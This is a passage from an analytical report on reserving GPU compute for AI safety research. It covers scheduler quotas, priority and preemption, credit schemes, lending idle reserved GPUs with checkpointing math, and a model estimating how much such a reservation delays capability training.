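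A lab can also let safety jobs interrupt others. In Slurm, the administrator lists which QOS levels the safety QOS may preempt and can set a minimum time a job runs before another job can preempt it. The University of Luxembourg's computing service, ULHPC, has QOS levels from low to urgent, plus a preemptible "besteffort" level.

### How long jobs wait

A simple queueing model shows how much priority helps safety jobs and delays the others. One server runs one job at a time. Jobs arrive at random, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution with the same average for every type of job. That average, called the service time, is the unit for all times below. The server is busy a fraction ρ = 0.95 of the time.

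Under first come, first served, a new job finds N jobs ahead of it on average. If job lengths are exponential, the job in progress still needs a full service time on average, however long it has been running. The new job waits for the jobs ahead of it and then runs, so its average total time in the system, measured in mean service times, is T = N + 1.

Little's law gives a second equation. It states that the average number of jobs in a system equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one stays. Here ρ jobs arrive per service time, so N = ρT. Substituting this into the first equation gives

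T = ρT + 1, and so T = 1 / (1 − ρ) = 1 / 0.05 = 20.

Every job spends 20 service times in the system, 19 of them waiting.

Now let safety jobs, which take 10 percent of capacity, interrupt all others. They wait only for other safety jobs, so the same formula applies with ρₛ = 0.10 in place of ρ:

Tₛ = 1 / (1 − ρₛ) = 1 / 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

For the other jobs, the order of service makes no difference to the total number in the system, because the server finishes jobs at the same rate whichever type it runs. That total is ρT = 19. Safety jobs account for 0.10 × 1.11, or 0.11 of it, which leaves 18.89. The others arrive at a rate of 0.85 per service time, so by Little's law each spends 18.89 / 0.85, or about 22.2, service times in the system. In general,

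Tₒ = 1 / ((1 − ρₛ)(1 − ρ)).

Safety jobs finish 18 times sooner, and the other jobs take 11 percent longer. This trade-off looks favorable because safety jobs are a small share of the load. The table shows how it changes when more work has top priority.

| Load with top priority | Other load | Time for top-priority jobs | Time for other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | none | 20 |
| 10% | 85% | 1.1 | 22.2 |
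| 14% | 85% | 1.2 | 116 |
| 70% | 25% | 3.3 | 66.7 |

In the third row, safety researchers submit 40 percent more work and nobody else cuts back. The server is then 99 percent busy, and the other jobs take five times as long. In the last row, managers also give top priority to a product launch that takes 60 percent of capacity. Safety jobs then take three times as long as when they alone had priority, because priority guarantees only a rank, which helps less when more teams hold it.

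Most of the benefit in this model comes from skipping the queue rather than from interrupting jobs. If safety jobs go next but must let the current job finish, their average wait W, measured in service times, is 0.95 for the job in progress plus 0.10W for safety jobs ahead of them. That gives W = 1.06 and a total of about 2.1 service times. But the model gives all jobs the same average length. In a lab where a training run can last for months, an hour-long safety test benefits little from being next in the queue if it must wait for the run to finish. The model also assumes that interrupted jobs resume without losing any work, but real jobs lose some.

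Jobs that need many GPUs at once do worse than these formulas suggest. A real cluster is more like thousands of servers side by side, which helps small jobs. When 95 percent of 10,000 GPUs are busy, 500 are free, so a job for one GPU can start immediately, but a job for 1,000 GPUs must wait until that many are free at the same time.

If the scheduler can't interrupt running jobs, it has to hold GPUs idle as they become free until it has enough for the large job. Suppose running jobs last ten days on average and end at random times. The 9,500 busy GPUs then become free at a rate of about 40 an hour. Collecting the missing 500 takes almost 13 hours and wastes about 3,200 GPU-hours. If the scheduler gives the freed GPUs to small jobs instead, the large job might never start.

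Administrators have to choose between leaving GPUs idle while a large job waits and letting smaller jobs delay it. Kueue's "StrictFIFO" setting makes newer jobs wait behind an older one that doesn't fit, while the default, "BestEffortFIFO", lets them pass. Slurm can book future GPUs for a waiting job, and SchedMD warns that turning this off for the wrong class of jobs could leave larger ones waiting indefinitely. Preemption gets a large safety job started sooner, but a training run usually can't continue after losing some of its GPUs. To free 500 GPUs, the scheduler may have to stop a run that uses 4,000.

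### Sharing several resources, and rewarding teams that lend

Teams share other hardware besides GPUs. For example, researchers testing an AI agent may need many CPU cores to run the software that the agent operates. In 2011, Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed dominant resource fairness for dividing several kinds of resource among users. A team's dominant share is the largest fraction it holds of any one resource. The scheduler keeps allocating resources to the team with the smallest dominant share until a resource runs out.

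Suppose the 10,000 GPUs come with 200,000 CPU cores, and only two teams use them. Safety tests need 40 cores for each GPU, and capability training needs 10. Cores are the safety team's dominant resource, so its dominant share with x GPUs is 40x / 200,000. GPUs are the capability team's dominant resource, so its dominant share with y GPUs is y / 10,000. Dominant resource fairness makes these shares equal, which means y = 2x. The safety team then gets 3,333 GPUs and the capability team 6,667, each has a dominant share of two thirds, and no GPU or core is left over. If the lab instead gave each team half of everything, the safety team could run only 2,500 GPUs and the capability team 5,000, so both teams get a third more under dominant resource fairness.

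The example lab has promised safety 15 percent rather than an equal share, so it would give safety a smaller weight. If 1,500 GPUs come with a proportional 30,000 cores, these tests can keep only 750 of the GPUs busy, so the model clause should also mention CPU cores, memory and storage. According to Kueue's *Fair Sharing*, Kueue also uses dominant shares, but only to divide the capacity that teams borrow from each other, and it leaves their own quotas unchanged.

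*Stateful Dominant Resource Fairness*, by Sadok, Campista and Costa, points out that dominant resource fairness takes no account of past use. That is a problem for researchers who alternate between large experiments and weeks of analysis. Suppose the safety and capability teams each own 1,000 GPUs in a shared pool. For three weeks, the safety team uses 400 of its GPUs and the capability team borrows the other 600. In the fourth week, each team wants 1,600. A scheduler that ignores past use gives each of them 1,000, so the safety team gets nothing in return for three weeks of lending.

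*Karma* (2023) presents a scheme in which teams donate the resources they don't need in each period and earn credits when another team borrows them. When demand exceeds supply, teams with more credits have a stronger claim. In a simplified version of the example, safety research would start the fourth week with credits for 1,800 GPU-weeks and could run its full 1,600 GPUs, leaving 400 for capability research.

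The Karma paper proves that teams can't gain by misstating their needs, even when nobody can predict future demand. A safety team with reserved GPUs may run pointless jobs to look busy if it fears losing the GPUs it doesn't use. Under Karma, it does better by lending them. Slurm's fair-share also favours teams that have used little, but does so whether or not anyone else benefited from the GPUs they left unused.

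Credits could also weaken a reservation. After several large experiments, the safety team would have few credits left and could lose GPUs to a team with more. To prevent that, a lab can keep the 1,500 GPUs as a fixed quota and use credits only to divide the remaining GPUs.

Most related research is about settings other than computing. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Nax and colleagues (2024) tested non-tradable credits in an experiment with people. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) proposes them for public resources such as electricity, roads and water. Neither paper is about GPU clusters, so it is uncertain how well such credits would work among competing teams in an AI lab.

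### Credits that managers grant

In many labs, managers grant credits instead. A researcher applies with a project, receives a budget of GPU-hours, and has to apply again once jobs have used it up. Slurm supports this with a limit on a QOS's total GPU-minutes and a "NoDecay" flag, which stops the budget from refilling until an administrator raises it. Kueue can convert different GPU models into common units, such as 10 credits for one model and 40 for a faster one, but these units measure how much hardware a job holds at once and become available again when the job ends.

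A budget limits what a team may use but doesn't ensure that GPUs will be free. Over a 90-day quarter, the example cluster supplies 21.6 million GPU-hours. Suppose the lab grants credits for all of them, and by day 60 the teams have used half. They still hold 10.8 million credits, but the cluster can supply only 7.2 million GPU-hours in the remaining 30 days, so a third of those credits can't be used. Managers could charge more credits at busy times to encourage teams to run jobs earlier.

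Credits also leave the decision with whoever grants them. Researchers at OpenAI must apply to top executives for computing credits, according to a February 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times, based on interviews with 10 current and former employees. Several people close to the company said that researchers who don't work on language models had often been refused credits in recent months, or had received too few to validate their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected because executives considered their work less relevant to ChatGPT.

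Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data. People close to him said the company's leadership rejected his requests for more compute and staff despite his seniority. He left in January 2026 after seven years. According to people familiar with the dispute, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's approach and thought the company's existing language-model design was more promising. A credit system is meant to allocate compute through scientific judgements like this one, and Pachocki may have been right.

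Mark Chen rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting long-term research. He said such research took most of the company's compute and pointed to "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. Both accounts could be true if most of the compute goes to long-term research on language models while researchers in other fields have trouble getting any.

The report doesn't describe what happened to safety teams' requests for credits, but Kahn's sources said that executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests for extra GPUs in 2023 and 2024. In both cases, people outside the company's main line of work depended on executives who had other uses for the compute. A reservation is supposed to protect safety research from that dependence, so credits are a poor way to provide one unless someone independent of those executives grants them.

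### When each form suits

The model clause promises GPUs at all times, which neither priority nor credits can ensure alone. A quota can, if it reserves whole servers and lets safety researchers stop borrowers' jobs, and it wastes much less compute than a separate cluster. The example lab could combine a quota with credits and priority. The head of safety research could use credits to divide the 1,500 GPUs among projects, and safety jobs that exceed the quota could have priority over other teams' experiments.

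| Form of access | What safety researchers can rely on | Main waste or weakness | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cluster | particular machines, always theirs | GPUs stand idle when safety jobs don't fill them, and larger jobs never fit | steady use, tests that need isolation, or a lab that wants idle GPUs kept from training |
| Quota counted in GPUs | a number of GPUs, if they can stop borrowers' jobs | free GPUs may be too scattered to use | many small jobs |
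| Quota of whole servers or racks | GPUs that are close enough together for large jobs | harder to set up, and other teams' jobs get interrupted | large experiments with quiet periods between them |
| Priority with preemption | an early start, while few others have the same rank | no fixed amount, and long delays for others if safety's load grows | small, urgent jobs such as tests before a release |
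| Fair-share | a larger claim after a period of low use | no GPUs guaranteed on a given day | dividing compute among safety teams |
| Credits for lending | a stronger claim later in return for GPUs lent now | little evidence from AI labs, and heavy users lose rank | sharing what is left after quotas |
| Credits from managers | a budget, for as long as managers renew it | depends on managers' priorities, and GPUs may be busy | choosing among projects within a reservation |

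## Lending idle reserved compute and getting it back

A quota wastes less compute than a separate cluster only if other teams can use the reserved GPUs when safety researchers don't need them (idle-time lending). When the safety researchers need the GPUs again, the scheduler has to stop the borrowers' jobs (preemption, or eviction), and the borrowers lose some of their work. Lending efficiency is the fraction of lent GPU-hours that becomes useful work after those losses.

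### Why reserved chips stand idle

Researchers need many GPUs during a large experiment and few while they analyse the results. The next experiment usually depends on those results, so they can't start it early to use the idle GPUs.

*DeepShare* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a week of this pattern on a university cluster of 219 GPUs, where 12 groups had fixed monthly quotas. Researchers submitted most jobs in the daytime. A burst of jobs would use up a group's whole quota, and the same GPUs then stood idle until the group's next busy period. Short exploratory jobs made up 62 percent of submissions but only 11 percent of GPU-hours, and they typically waited 47 minutes and ran for less than 30.

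Demand for compute varies similarly at companies. In *GFS*, Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied a cluster of 10,365 GPUs at Alibaba. Demand from four organisations that shared its A100 GPUs peaked between 10 a.m. and midnight, and one organisation's demand fell by 36 percent at weekends. Another's ranged from 67 to 90 GPUs, so if it had reserved enough for its peak, about a quarter would have been idle when demand was lowest.

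The newest figures come from Alibaba's 2026 trace, a log of jobs and machines. The company's fleet grew from 111,321 GPUs to 155,410 during the period the trace covers. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) calculates that jobs demanded about 43 percent of the GPU-hours available. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) found much higher usage over 11 months on two Meta research clusters with a combined 24,000 GPUs.

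| Cluster | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2026 trace | GPU-hours demanded, as a share of supply | 43% |
| Alibaba, October 2024 | GPUs allocated to jobs | 74% of A100s, 68% of H800s |
| Meta, two research clusters | cluster utilisation | 83% and 85% |
| University, one week | how heavily jobs used the GPUs' processors | 20% |

The university figure is so low partly because it measures how busy the GPUs are, not how many are allocated. A job can hold a GPU without using it, for instance while a researcher looks for a bug. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes this state in an academic cluster with many debugging runs and interactive sessions. A scheduler can easily lend a GPU that no job holds, but it usually can't lend an idle one that a job still holds.

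Meta's research clusters are probably the closest match to a frontier lab's, since they had more work than their chips could run. But a single team's reservation would probably be idle more often than a whole cluster, where one team's quiet week often coincides with another's busy one.

In the example lab, the original 500 safety GPUs are always busy, and safety researchers use an average of 60 percent of the 1,000 added GPUs. The lab lends out the rest, an average of 400 GPUs, or 9,600 GPU-hours a day. The number on loan changes by the hour. For example, safety researchers might use all 1,000 added GPUs for ten hours every weekday and about 430 the rest of the week, which averages 60 percent.

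Reserved chips may sit idle at the same times that other chips are available. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses fewer servers to answer customers at night and gives the rest to research and training, according to its own account in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. At a lab with the same daily pattern, the safety team would have the most GPUs to lend at 3 a.m., when they would be least useful to borrowers.

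### One loan from start to finish

Suppose safety jobs hold 600 of the 1,000 GPUs at seven on a Tuesday evening.

1. The scheduler finds 400 GPUs that no job holds and decides how many to lend. It could lend them all, as the example lab does. GFS, the scheduler that Duan and colleagues built, instead forecasts the owners' demand and lends only what a high estimate leaves over. If there is a 90 percent chance that safety researchers will need no more than 700 GPUs in the next hour, it lends 300.
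2. The scheduler admits borrowers whose users have agreed that it may stop their jobs. A capability researcher starts 50 evaluations on eight GPUs each.
3. At eleven, a safety researcher submits a job for 200 GPUs. This brings the team's total to 800, which is within its quota, so the scheduler has to recover 200 GPUs.
4. The scheduler chooses which evaluations to stop. GFS multiplies each job's GPUs by the time since its last checkpoint. A job that saved 3 minutes ago has 0.4 GPU-hours of work at risk, and one that saved 30 minutes ago has 4. The scheduler stops the 25 jobs with the least at risk.
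5. Those jobs receive notice, save a checkpoint if they have time, and exit. Cloud providers typically give about 30 seconds. The scheduler kills any job that is still running at the deadline.
6. The safety job starts. The evaluations go back into the queue and resume from their checkpoints when they get GPUs again.

Borrowers wait less and their jobs finish sooner when the scheduler forecasts owners' demand well and chooses carefully which jobs to stop. Duan and colleagues simulated a cluster of 2,296 GPUs using recorded jobs. Borrowers waited less than ten minutes on average with a new forecasting method, but almost three hours when the scheduler assumed that each owner would need as much as in its busiest hour of the previous week, a method Alibaba had used. When the scheduler chose at random which jobs to stop, borrowers' jobs took 16 percent longer to finish. Owners waited less than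 30 seconds in every case.

DeepShare, a scheduler that Wang and colleagues designed, also estimates how long each job still has to run. It tends to avoid interrupting jobs that are nearly finished or that it has already interrupted several times, so the same experiment doesn't lose its GPUs every night.

Evictions can be very frequent in practice. On Alibaba's cluster, the scheduler evicted preemptible jobs in an average of 49.5 percent of their runs over four weeks. The rate ranged from 2.3 percent at quiet times to 93.5 percent in the late morning. About two thirds of the evictions happened when high-priority jobs claimed quotas reserved for them, as a safety team would. If every run had a 49.5 percent chance of eviction, a job would need about two runs on average to finish. At 93.5 percent, it would need more than 15.

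Duan and colleagues report that evictions fell below 10 percent of runs after Alibaba adopted the GFS scheduler. But they date both this rate and the 49.5 percent average to October 2024, so it is unclear how much of the difference GFS caused.

### How much work evictions destroy

A job that is stopped without warning loses everything it has done since its last checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints limit the loss, but many jobs have to pause while they save. The best interval balances the time spent saving against the work lost when a job is stopped.

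Suppose a save takes C = 2 minutes, evictions come every M = 240 minutes on average, and the job saves every T minutes. It spends a fraction C/T of its time saving. An eviction comes halfway between two checkpoints on average, so the job also loses T/2 minutes of work in every M. The total fraction wasted is

C/T + T/(2M).

Setting the derivative, −C/T² + 1/(2M), to zero gives the best interval:

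T = √(2CM) = √(2 × 2 × 240) ≈ 31 minutes.

This is the Young–Daly formula. Young derived it in 1974 for computers that fail at random, and Daly later refined it to include recovery time, according to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013). An eviction affects a job in much the same way as a failure. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that the least time is wasted when the time spent saving equals the time lost to failures. Here the job spends 2/31, or about 6.5 percent, of its time saving and loses 15.5/240, also about 6.5 percent, to evictions, for a total of about 13 percent.

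A stopped job must also reload its checkpoint and restart its software. If that takes ten minutes after each eviction, restarting takes up 10/240, or about 4 percent, of the time. Lending efficiency is therefore 1 − 0.129 − 0.042, or about 0.83, so the 400 lent GPUs do as much useful work as 332 uninterrupted GPUs. Interruptions waste about 1,640 GPU-hours a day, but without lending, all 9,600 would go unused.

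More exact formulas barely change the answer. Kokolis and colleagues estimate the useful share of a job's time, when queues are short, as

(1 − (R + T/2)/M) / (1 + C/T),

where R is the restart time. With the example's values, this gives 0.84. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, include the restart time when they choose the interval, which raises it from 31 minutes to 34.

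Users don't need to get the interval exactly right, but saving too often is worse than saving a little too rarely. In the example, hourly checkpoints, which Kokolis and colleagues found typical of larger jobs at Meta, would waste about 16 percent instead of 13, while checkpoints every ten minutes would waste 22 percent.

The result depends much more on how often evictions happen and how quickly jobs can save and restart. Each row below for evictions without notice uses the best checkpoint interval for that row's values.

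| Situation | Saving and lost work | Restarts | Lending efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 12.9% | 4.2% | 0.83 |
| Five-minute saves and 20-minute restarts | 20.4% | 8.3% | 0.71 |
| An eviction every hour | 25.8% | 16.7% | 0.58 |
| An eviction every 12 hours | 7.5% | 1.4% | 0.91 |
| An eviction every 4 hours, with time to save first | 0.8% | 4.2% | 0.95 |
| An eviction every 14 hours, at a known time | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.99 |

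The slower times in the second row are realistic. Kokolis and colleagues give times of about five minutes for a save and five to 20 minutes for a restart on Meta's clusters.

### What advance notice is worth

If borrowers get enough notice to save, they lose no work to evictions. They need regular checkpoints only to protect against hardware failures, which are rare for small jobs. At the failure rate of Meta's larger cluster, a job on four servers would fail about once in 38 days, so the checkpoints it saves before each eviction would protect it well enough. The job then loses twelve minutes per eviction, two to save and ten to restart. Efficiency rises from 0.83 to 0.95, so the 400 lent GPUs do the work of 380 instead of 332.

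A job running on borrowed GPUs needs enough notice to save its progress before they are taken back. With the usual 30 seconds, a job that needs two minutes to save loses as much work as it would with no warning. Five minutes would be enough for most of the jobs considered here, and the only drawback for safety researchers is that their jobs start five minutes later when they need GPUs that have been lent out.

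Predictable evictions waste even less work. If safety researchers take back their GPUs at 9:00 every weekday morning, a borrower can run for 14 hours overnight and save its progress at 8:50. Booking large experiments a day ahead also reduces lost work, because the scheduler can then lend the GPUs to jobs that will finish in time.

When the lab can't give borrowers notice before reclaiming GPUs, software can save a copy of the job while the GPUs keep calculating. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) models jobs that continue at reduced speed during a save. If a borrower keeps 90 percent of its speed during a save, it should save about every ten minutes, and the loss from saving and repeated work falls from 13 percent to about 5 percent. Efficiency would then be about 0.91 without notice, but the lab needs enough fast storage to handle three times as many saves.

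### Which jobs can borrow

Jobs suit borrowed compute best when a lab can divide them into small, independent pieces. An evaluation may ask a model thousands of separate questions, so when the owner reclaims the compute, only the questions in progress are interrupted. The same is true of batch inference, in which a model processes many documents or prompts with no customer waiting. Small training experiments are also suitable, since each uses few GPUs and can restart without affecting the others.

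Small jobs also let the scheduler return only as many GPUs as the owners need. If a safety researcher wants eight GPUs, the scheduler can stop one eight-GPU evaluation. If a single training run held all 400 GPUs, taking back eight would stop the whole run, and the other 392 would sit idle until the run restarted or other jobs took them.

A large synchronised training run is the worst use for borrowed compute, because losing one server stops the whole run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a language model on 6,144 GPUs in 21.9 days, with 103 recoveries from interruptions. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the next training step, and the run then took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of its normal efficiency. In all, a typical restart set the run back about an hour.

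Suppose a team training on its own 4,000 GPUs borrows 400 more for four hours. The loan provides 1,600 GPU-hours, but the run has to restart once to add the borrowed GPUs and again to give them up. If each restart stops the team's own GPUs for 9.7 minutes, the two restarts lose about 1,290 GPU-hours, and at least another 450 are lost while the run slowly returns to full speed. The run would have made more progress without the loan. A planned restart can be faster because nobody has to detect a failure, so a well-prepared team might gain a little from borrowing.

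Reinforcement learning is better suited to borrowed compute than its size suggests. A model attempts tasks, and a separate program, the trainer, updates it according to how well it did. Beam's developers used about 10,500 GPUs for this stage, with four to five times as many generating attempts as updating the model. When a server that generated attempts failed, they could replace it without restarting the job. When one fault took down several racks, they lost about 7 percent of the groups of attempts in a batch. If the trainer failed, however, they had to restart from a checkpoint.

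A lab could therefore keep the trainer on dedicated GPUs and generate attempts on borrowed ones. Evictions would slow the supply of attempts but not stop the run. This is a drawback for anyone who wants the reservation to slow capability training, because it makes idle safety GPUs useful for some of the largest training jobs a lab runs.

Beam's developers also lent out reserved capacity. They used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack for the main job and kept eight as spares. Lower-priority jobs ran on the spares, and the scheduler could stop or move those jobs when the main job needed the GPUs. Across the 96 racks in the pretraining run, there were 768 spares, almost as many GPUs as the example lab adds for safety. The technology for lending and reclaiming chips at this scale therefore exists, though here it protected a capability run.

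### When managers refuse to evict a borrower

Lending can gradually weaken a reservation even if nobody intends it to. Borrowers come to rely on the extra GPUs and use them for work they would not otherwise have run. After six months, a capability team may have planned a model release around 400 borrowed GPUs. When safety researchers ask for them back, the team's manager will be tempted to say that the training run is too important to stop.

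The evidence that managers would give in to this temptation is indirect. OpenAI's executives reportedly refused to give the Superalignment team extra GPUs, but the team had not lent them those GPUs. Still, the incentive is strong. If a run keeps 400 borrowed GPUs for three weeks after their owners ask for them, safety researchers lose up to 201,600 GPU-hours. Stopping the run without warning would destroy at most about half an hour of work, or roughly 200 GPU-hours, and restarting it would use another 67.

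The remedy is automatic eviction, in which the scheduler stops borrowers' jobs as soon as safety researchers submit a job within their quota. Nobody has to approve the eviction because the administrator sets it up in advance, for example with Kueue's "Any" setting.

This rule will sometimes stop valuable work at a bad moment. The wait afterwards matters more than the lost half hour, because a full cluster may have no other GPUs for the run. A lab could let the head of safety research, but not the borrower, postpone an eviction. The withheld GPU-hours should then count as missing under the model clause, so the lab owes them in the next quarter.

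Automatic eviction can also disrupt other jobs needlessly when the owner's job is faulty. Kokolis and colleagues describe a 1,024-GPU job at Meta that failed and restarted 35 times, forcing the scheduler to preempt other jobs 548 times. After a safety job fails three times in a row, the example lab could require a person to check it before it can evict other jobs again. Safety researchers would lose some time if the third failure happened at night.

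### How quickly the chips must come back

Borrowers can also delay the return of chips by being slow to give them up, and rules meant to protect borrowers can cause the same delay. On Meta's clusters, the scheduler could not preempt a job until it had run for two hours. That helps short jobs finish, but under such a rule a safety researcher who needed GPUs at nine might have to wait until eleven.

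GFS gives borrowers some protection by forecasting how many GPUs the owners will leave free for one, two or four hours and lending only that many, but owners can still take them back early. In simulations, promising borrowers one or two hours made little difference to their waits. Promising four hours left fewer GPUs to lend and increased the average wait from about ten minutes to 52. Evictions stayed below 1.5 percent of runs in all three cases.

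The lab should set a maximum time for reclaiming GPUs reserved for safety work, regardless of what the borrower is running. The example lab could give borrowers five minutes' notice and require the safety job to start within ten minutes of the request. Borrowers whose jobs can't save within five minutes would have to accept losing unsaved work or not borrow. If safety researchers reclaimed all 400 GPUs every four hours and waited the full ten minutes each time, they would lose about 400 GPU-hours a day, or 1.7 percent of what the 1,000 GPUs supply.

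Lending fewer GPUs shortens the wait. If the lab always keeps 50 of the 1,000 GPUs free, small safety jobs can start at once, but up to 1,200 GPU-hours a day may sit idle. A written limit on the wait also needs a remedy for when the lab misses it. DeepShare was designed to return GPUs quickly to users with guaranteed quotas, but in a small test on 16 GPUs, Wang and colleagues reported that it met its service targets for those users 93 percent of the time.

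### Why the lab shouldn't cut the reservation to past use

A manager who sees that safety researchers use 600 of their 1,000 GPUs on average may propose a quota of 600, but that average includes nights and weekends. In the weekly pattern above, researchers use all 1,000 GPUs for 50 hours and about 430 for the other 118. With a quota of 600, they could no longer run their large daytime experiments, and their average use would fall to about 480. If the manager cut the quota to match again, average use would fall to about 445. Repeated cuts would bring the quota down toward the 430 GPUs that researchers use in their quietest hours.

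Each cut would look justified by the latest figures, but by the end researchers would have lost 570 GPUs at the busiest time of the week. To prevent this, the promise should bar the lab from reducing the reservation for low use while it is in effect.

This rule may leave the lab stuck with a reservation that was too large from the start, but lending limits the waste. If safety researchers never use more than 300 of the 1,000 GPUs, the lab can lend the other 700 at an efficiency of 0.83 and lose the equivalent of about 120 GPUs. If borrowers had enough notice to save their work, it would lose about 35. The lab can correct the reservation's size when it writes the next promise.

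Average use doesn't show whether a team needed few GPUs or asked for more and was turned away. DeepShare decides which team to serve first using a score that could help. The score is the number of GPUs a team receives divided by its quota or its current demand, whichever is smaller. Suppose safety researchers have a quota of 1,000 GPUs. If they ask for 600 and get 600, the score is 1, so they lose nothing by leaving 400 idle. If they get 600 after asking for either 1,000 or 3,000, the score is 0.6, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. A lab that recorded this score along with each day's peak demand could tell whether low use came from low demand or from refused requests.

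Use-based cuts also encourage teams to run filler jobs just to look busy. In the example, these jobs would occupy the 400 GPUs that the lab could have lent, and capability researchers would lose the equivalent of 332 GPUs. Banning use-based cuts removes the main reason for filler jobs. Fast reclaiming removes another, because researchers who can get their GPUs back in ten minutes have little need to hold on to them overnight.

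Some GPUs will still be idle because someone left a debugging session open. The lab could end sessions that have been idle for an hour and lend out their GPUs, although a researcher returning from a long meeting may have to set up the session again.

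## Estimating how much competing training runs slow down

The example lab takes 1,000 of its 10,000 GPUs from capability research and reserves them for safety. Capability research gets some of them back on loan, so it loses fewer than 1,000. Its progress probably also slows by a smaller percentage than its compute falls. Estimating the slowdown therefore means first estimating how much compute capability research loses, then how much that loss delays it.

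### How much compute capability research loses

Assume that the lab's stock of chips is fixed, that capability research gives up the whole reservation, and that it borrows all the reserved GPUs that safety researchers leave idle. Let r be the reserved share of the lab's compute, u the fraction of it that safety researchers use, and e the lending efficiency. Capability research gives up r and gets back r × (1 − u) × e in useful work, so it loses

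r × [1 − (1 − u) × e].

Suppose r is 10 percentage points, u is 0.6 and e is 0.8, slightly below the 0.83 for jobs evicted without notice. The loss is 10 × [1 − 0.4 × 0.8], or 6.8 points. In the example cluster, that is 680 GPUs. Safety researchers use 600 of them, and interruptions waste the equivalent of another 80.

The loss depends more on how much of the reservation safety researchers use than on how smoothly the lending works. If borrowers get enough notice to save their work and e rises to 0.95, capability research still loses 6.2 points. If safety researchers use only 30 percent of the reservation, the loss is 4.4 points.

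The formula fails if the idle GPUs go elsewhere. For example, if the lab lends them to customers, capability research loses the full 10 points. The loss would be smaller if the lab bought new chips because of the reservation.

### From lost compute to lost months

A lab that loses a fifth of its research compute doesn't necessarily make a fifth less progress, since its researchers can drop their least promising experiments first. Gan models this in the working paper of November 2026. The model follows a lab from AI that can do a programmer's job to AI that outperforms the top human experts. With half of its compute in capability research, the lab takes 18 months. Its pace at any moment is

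pace = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

Here K is the lab's total compute and x is the share used for capability research. The function φ(F) measures how productive research is when the lab's best model has capability F, and it rises tenfold along the path because stronger models speed up research. The exponent ε is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in pace from a one percent change in research compute, xK. Gan sets it at 1/2, so the pace varies with the square root of research compute. Halving that compute cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of what it was.

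The delay follows from what Gan calls the research clock, which measures time in accumulated research capacity instead of months.

1. Research capacity at any moment is √(xK). Dividing the pace equation by φ(F) shows that the capability a lab has reached depends only on the capacity it has accumulated so far.
2. The stock of compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve. The capacity accumulated by month t is therefore proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1.
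3. At full speed, the lab finishes at month 18, when this total is 2^(18/12) − 1, or about 1.83.
4. A lab with a smaller research share x accumulates capacity at m = √(x/0.5) times the full-speed rate. It finishes when m × (2^(t/12) − 1) = 1.83, which gives

t = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/m).

Taking 10 points outright leaves 40 percent of compute in capability research. Then m = √0.8 = 0.894 and t = 19.3, so the lab finishes about 1.3 months late. With lending, capability research has the equivalent of 43.2 percent of compute, so m is 0.930 and the delay is about 0.8 months, roughly two weeks shorter. Cutting capability research from 50 percent of compute to 25 percent delays the finish by 4.1 months.

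Growth in the chip stock keeps these delays short, because a slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. With a constant stock, the same three cuts would cause delays of 2.1, 1.4 and 7.5 months. The slowdown also shrinks over time. A lab with 40 percent of its compute in research starts out working 11 percent more slowly than it would have at full speed, but near the end it works only 4 percent more slowly than the full-speed lab did at the same capability level.

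### How far the estimate depends on its assumptions

Gan assumes the elasticity of 1/2 rather than estimating it from data. The table varies the elasticity but keeps the 18-month path and the six-month doubling. With an elasticity of 1, the pace is proportional to research compute.

| Elasticity | 6.8 points lost | 10 points lost | Research share halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 months | 0.8 months | 2.6 months |
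| 0.5 (Gan's value) | 0.8 months | 1.3 months | 4.1 months |
| 0.75 | 1.0 months | 1.6 months | 5.0 months |
| 1 | 1.1 months | 1.7 months | 5.4 months |

As long as compute keeps doubling every six months, losing 10 points delays a lab by at most 1.9 months, however high the elasticity. The loss leaves the lab with 80 percent of its planned research compute, which is what it would otherwise have had 1.9 months earlier. Slower growth makes the delay longer. If compute doubles only once a year, losing 10 points causes a delay of about 1.6 months with an elasticity of 1/2.

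These calculations suggest that a reservation can provide much more compute for safety research while slowing capability training only slightly. The example lab triples its safety compute and delays the end of an 18-month path by 5 to 7 percent. A delay of several months would require reserving far more compute or stopping some training directly.

The result depends on a scenario in which AI does much of the research. Gan took the scenario's length from the AI Futures Project's worked example, not from a lab's records. The model also leaves out researchers. If a lab moves its best engineers to safety along with the GPUs, capability research could slow more than estimated.

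### Why a very large run can lose more

The clock treats research compute as one divisible quantity, but some training runs need most of a lab's GPUs at once. Suppose capability researchers had planned a 90-day run on all 5,000 of their GPUs. If its speed is proportional to the number of GPUs, the run takes about 112 days on 4,000. The 400 lent GPUs don't help, because a synchronised run has to restart whenever it gains or loses GPUs. The run therefore takes 25 percent longer, although capability research as a whole loses only 13.6 percent of its compute.

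If the run needs at least 5,000 GPUs, it has to wait about two months. With the stock doubling every six months, that is how long capability research's remaining 40 percent takes to reach 5,000 GPUs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an argument that labs have already stopped scaling up pretraining partly because they ran out of GPUs.

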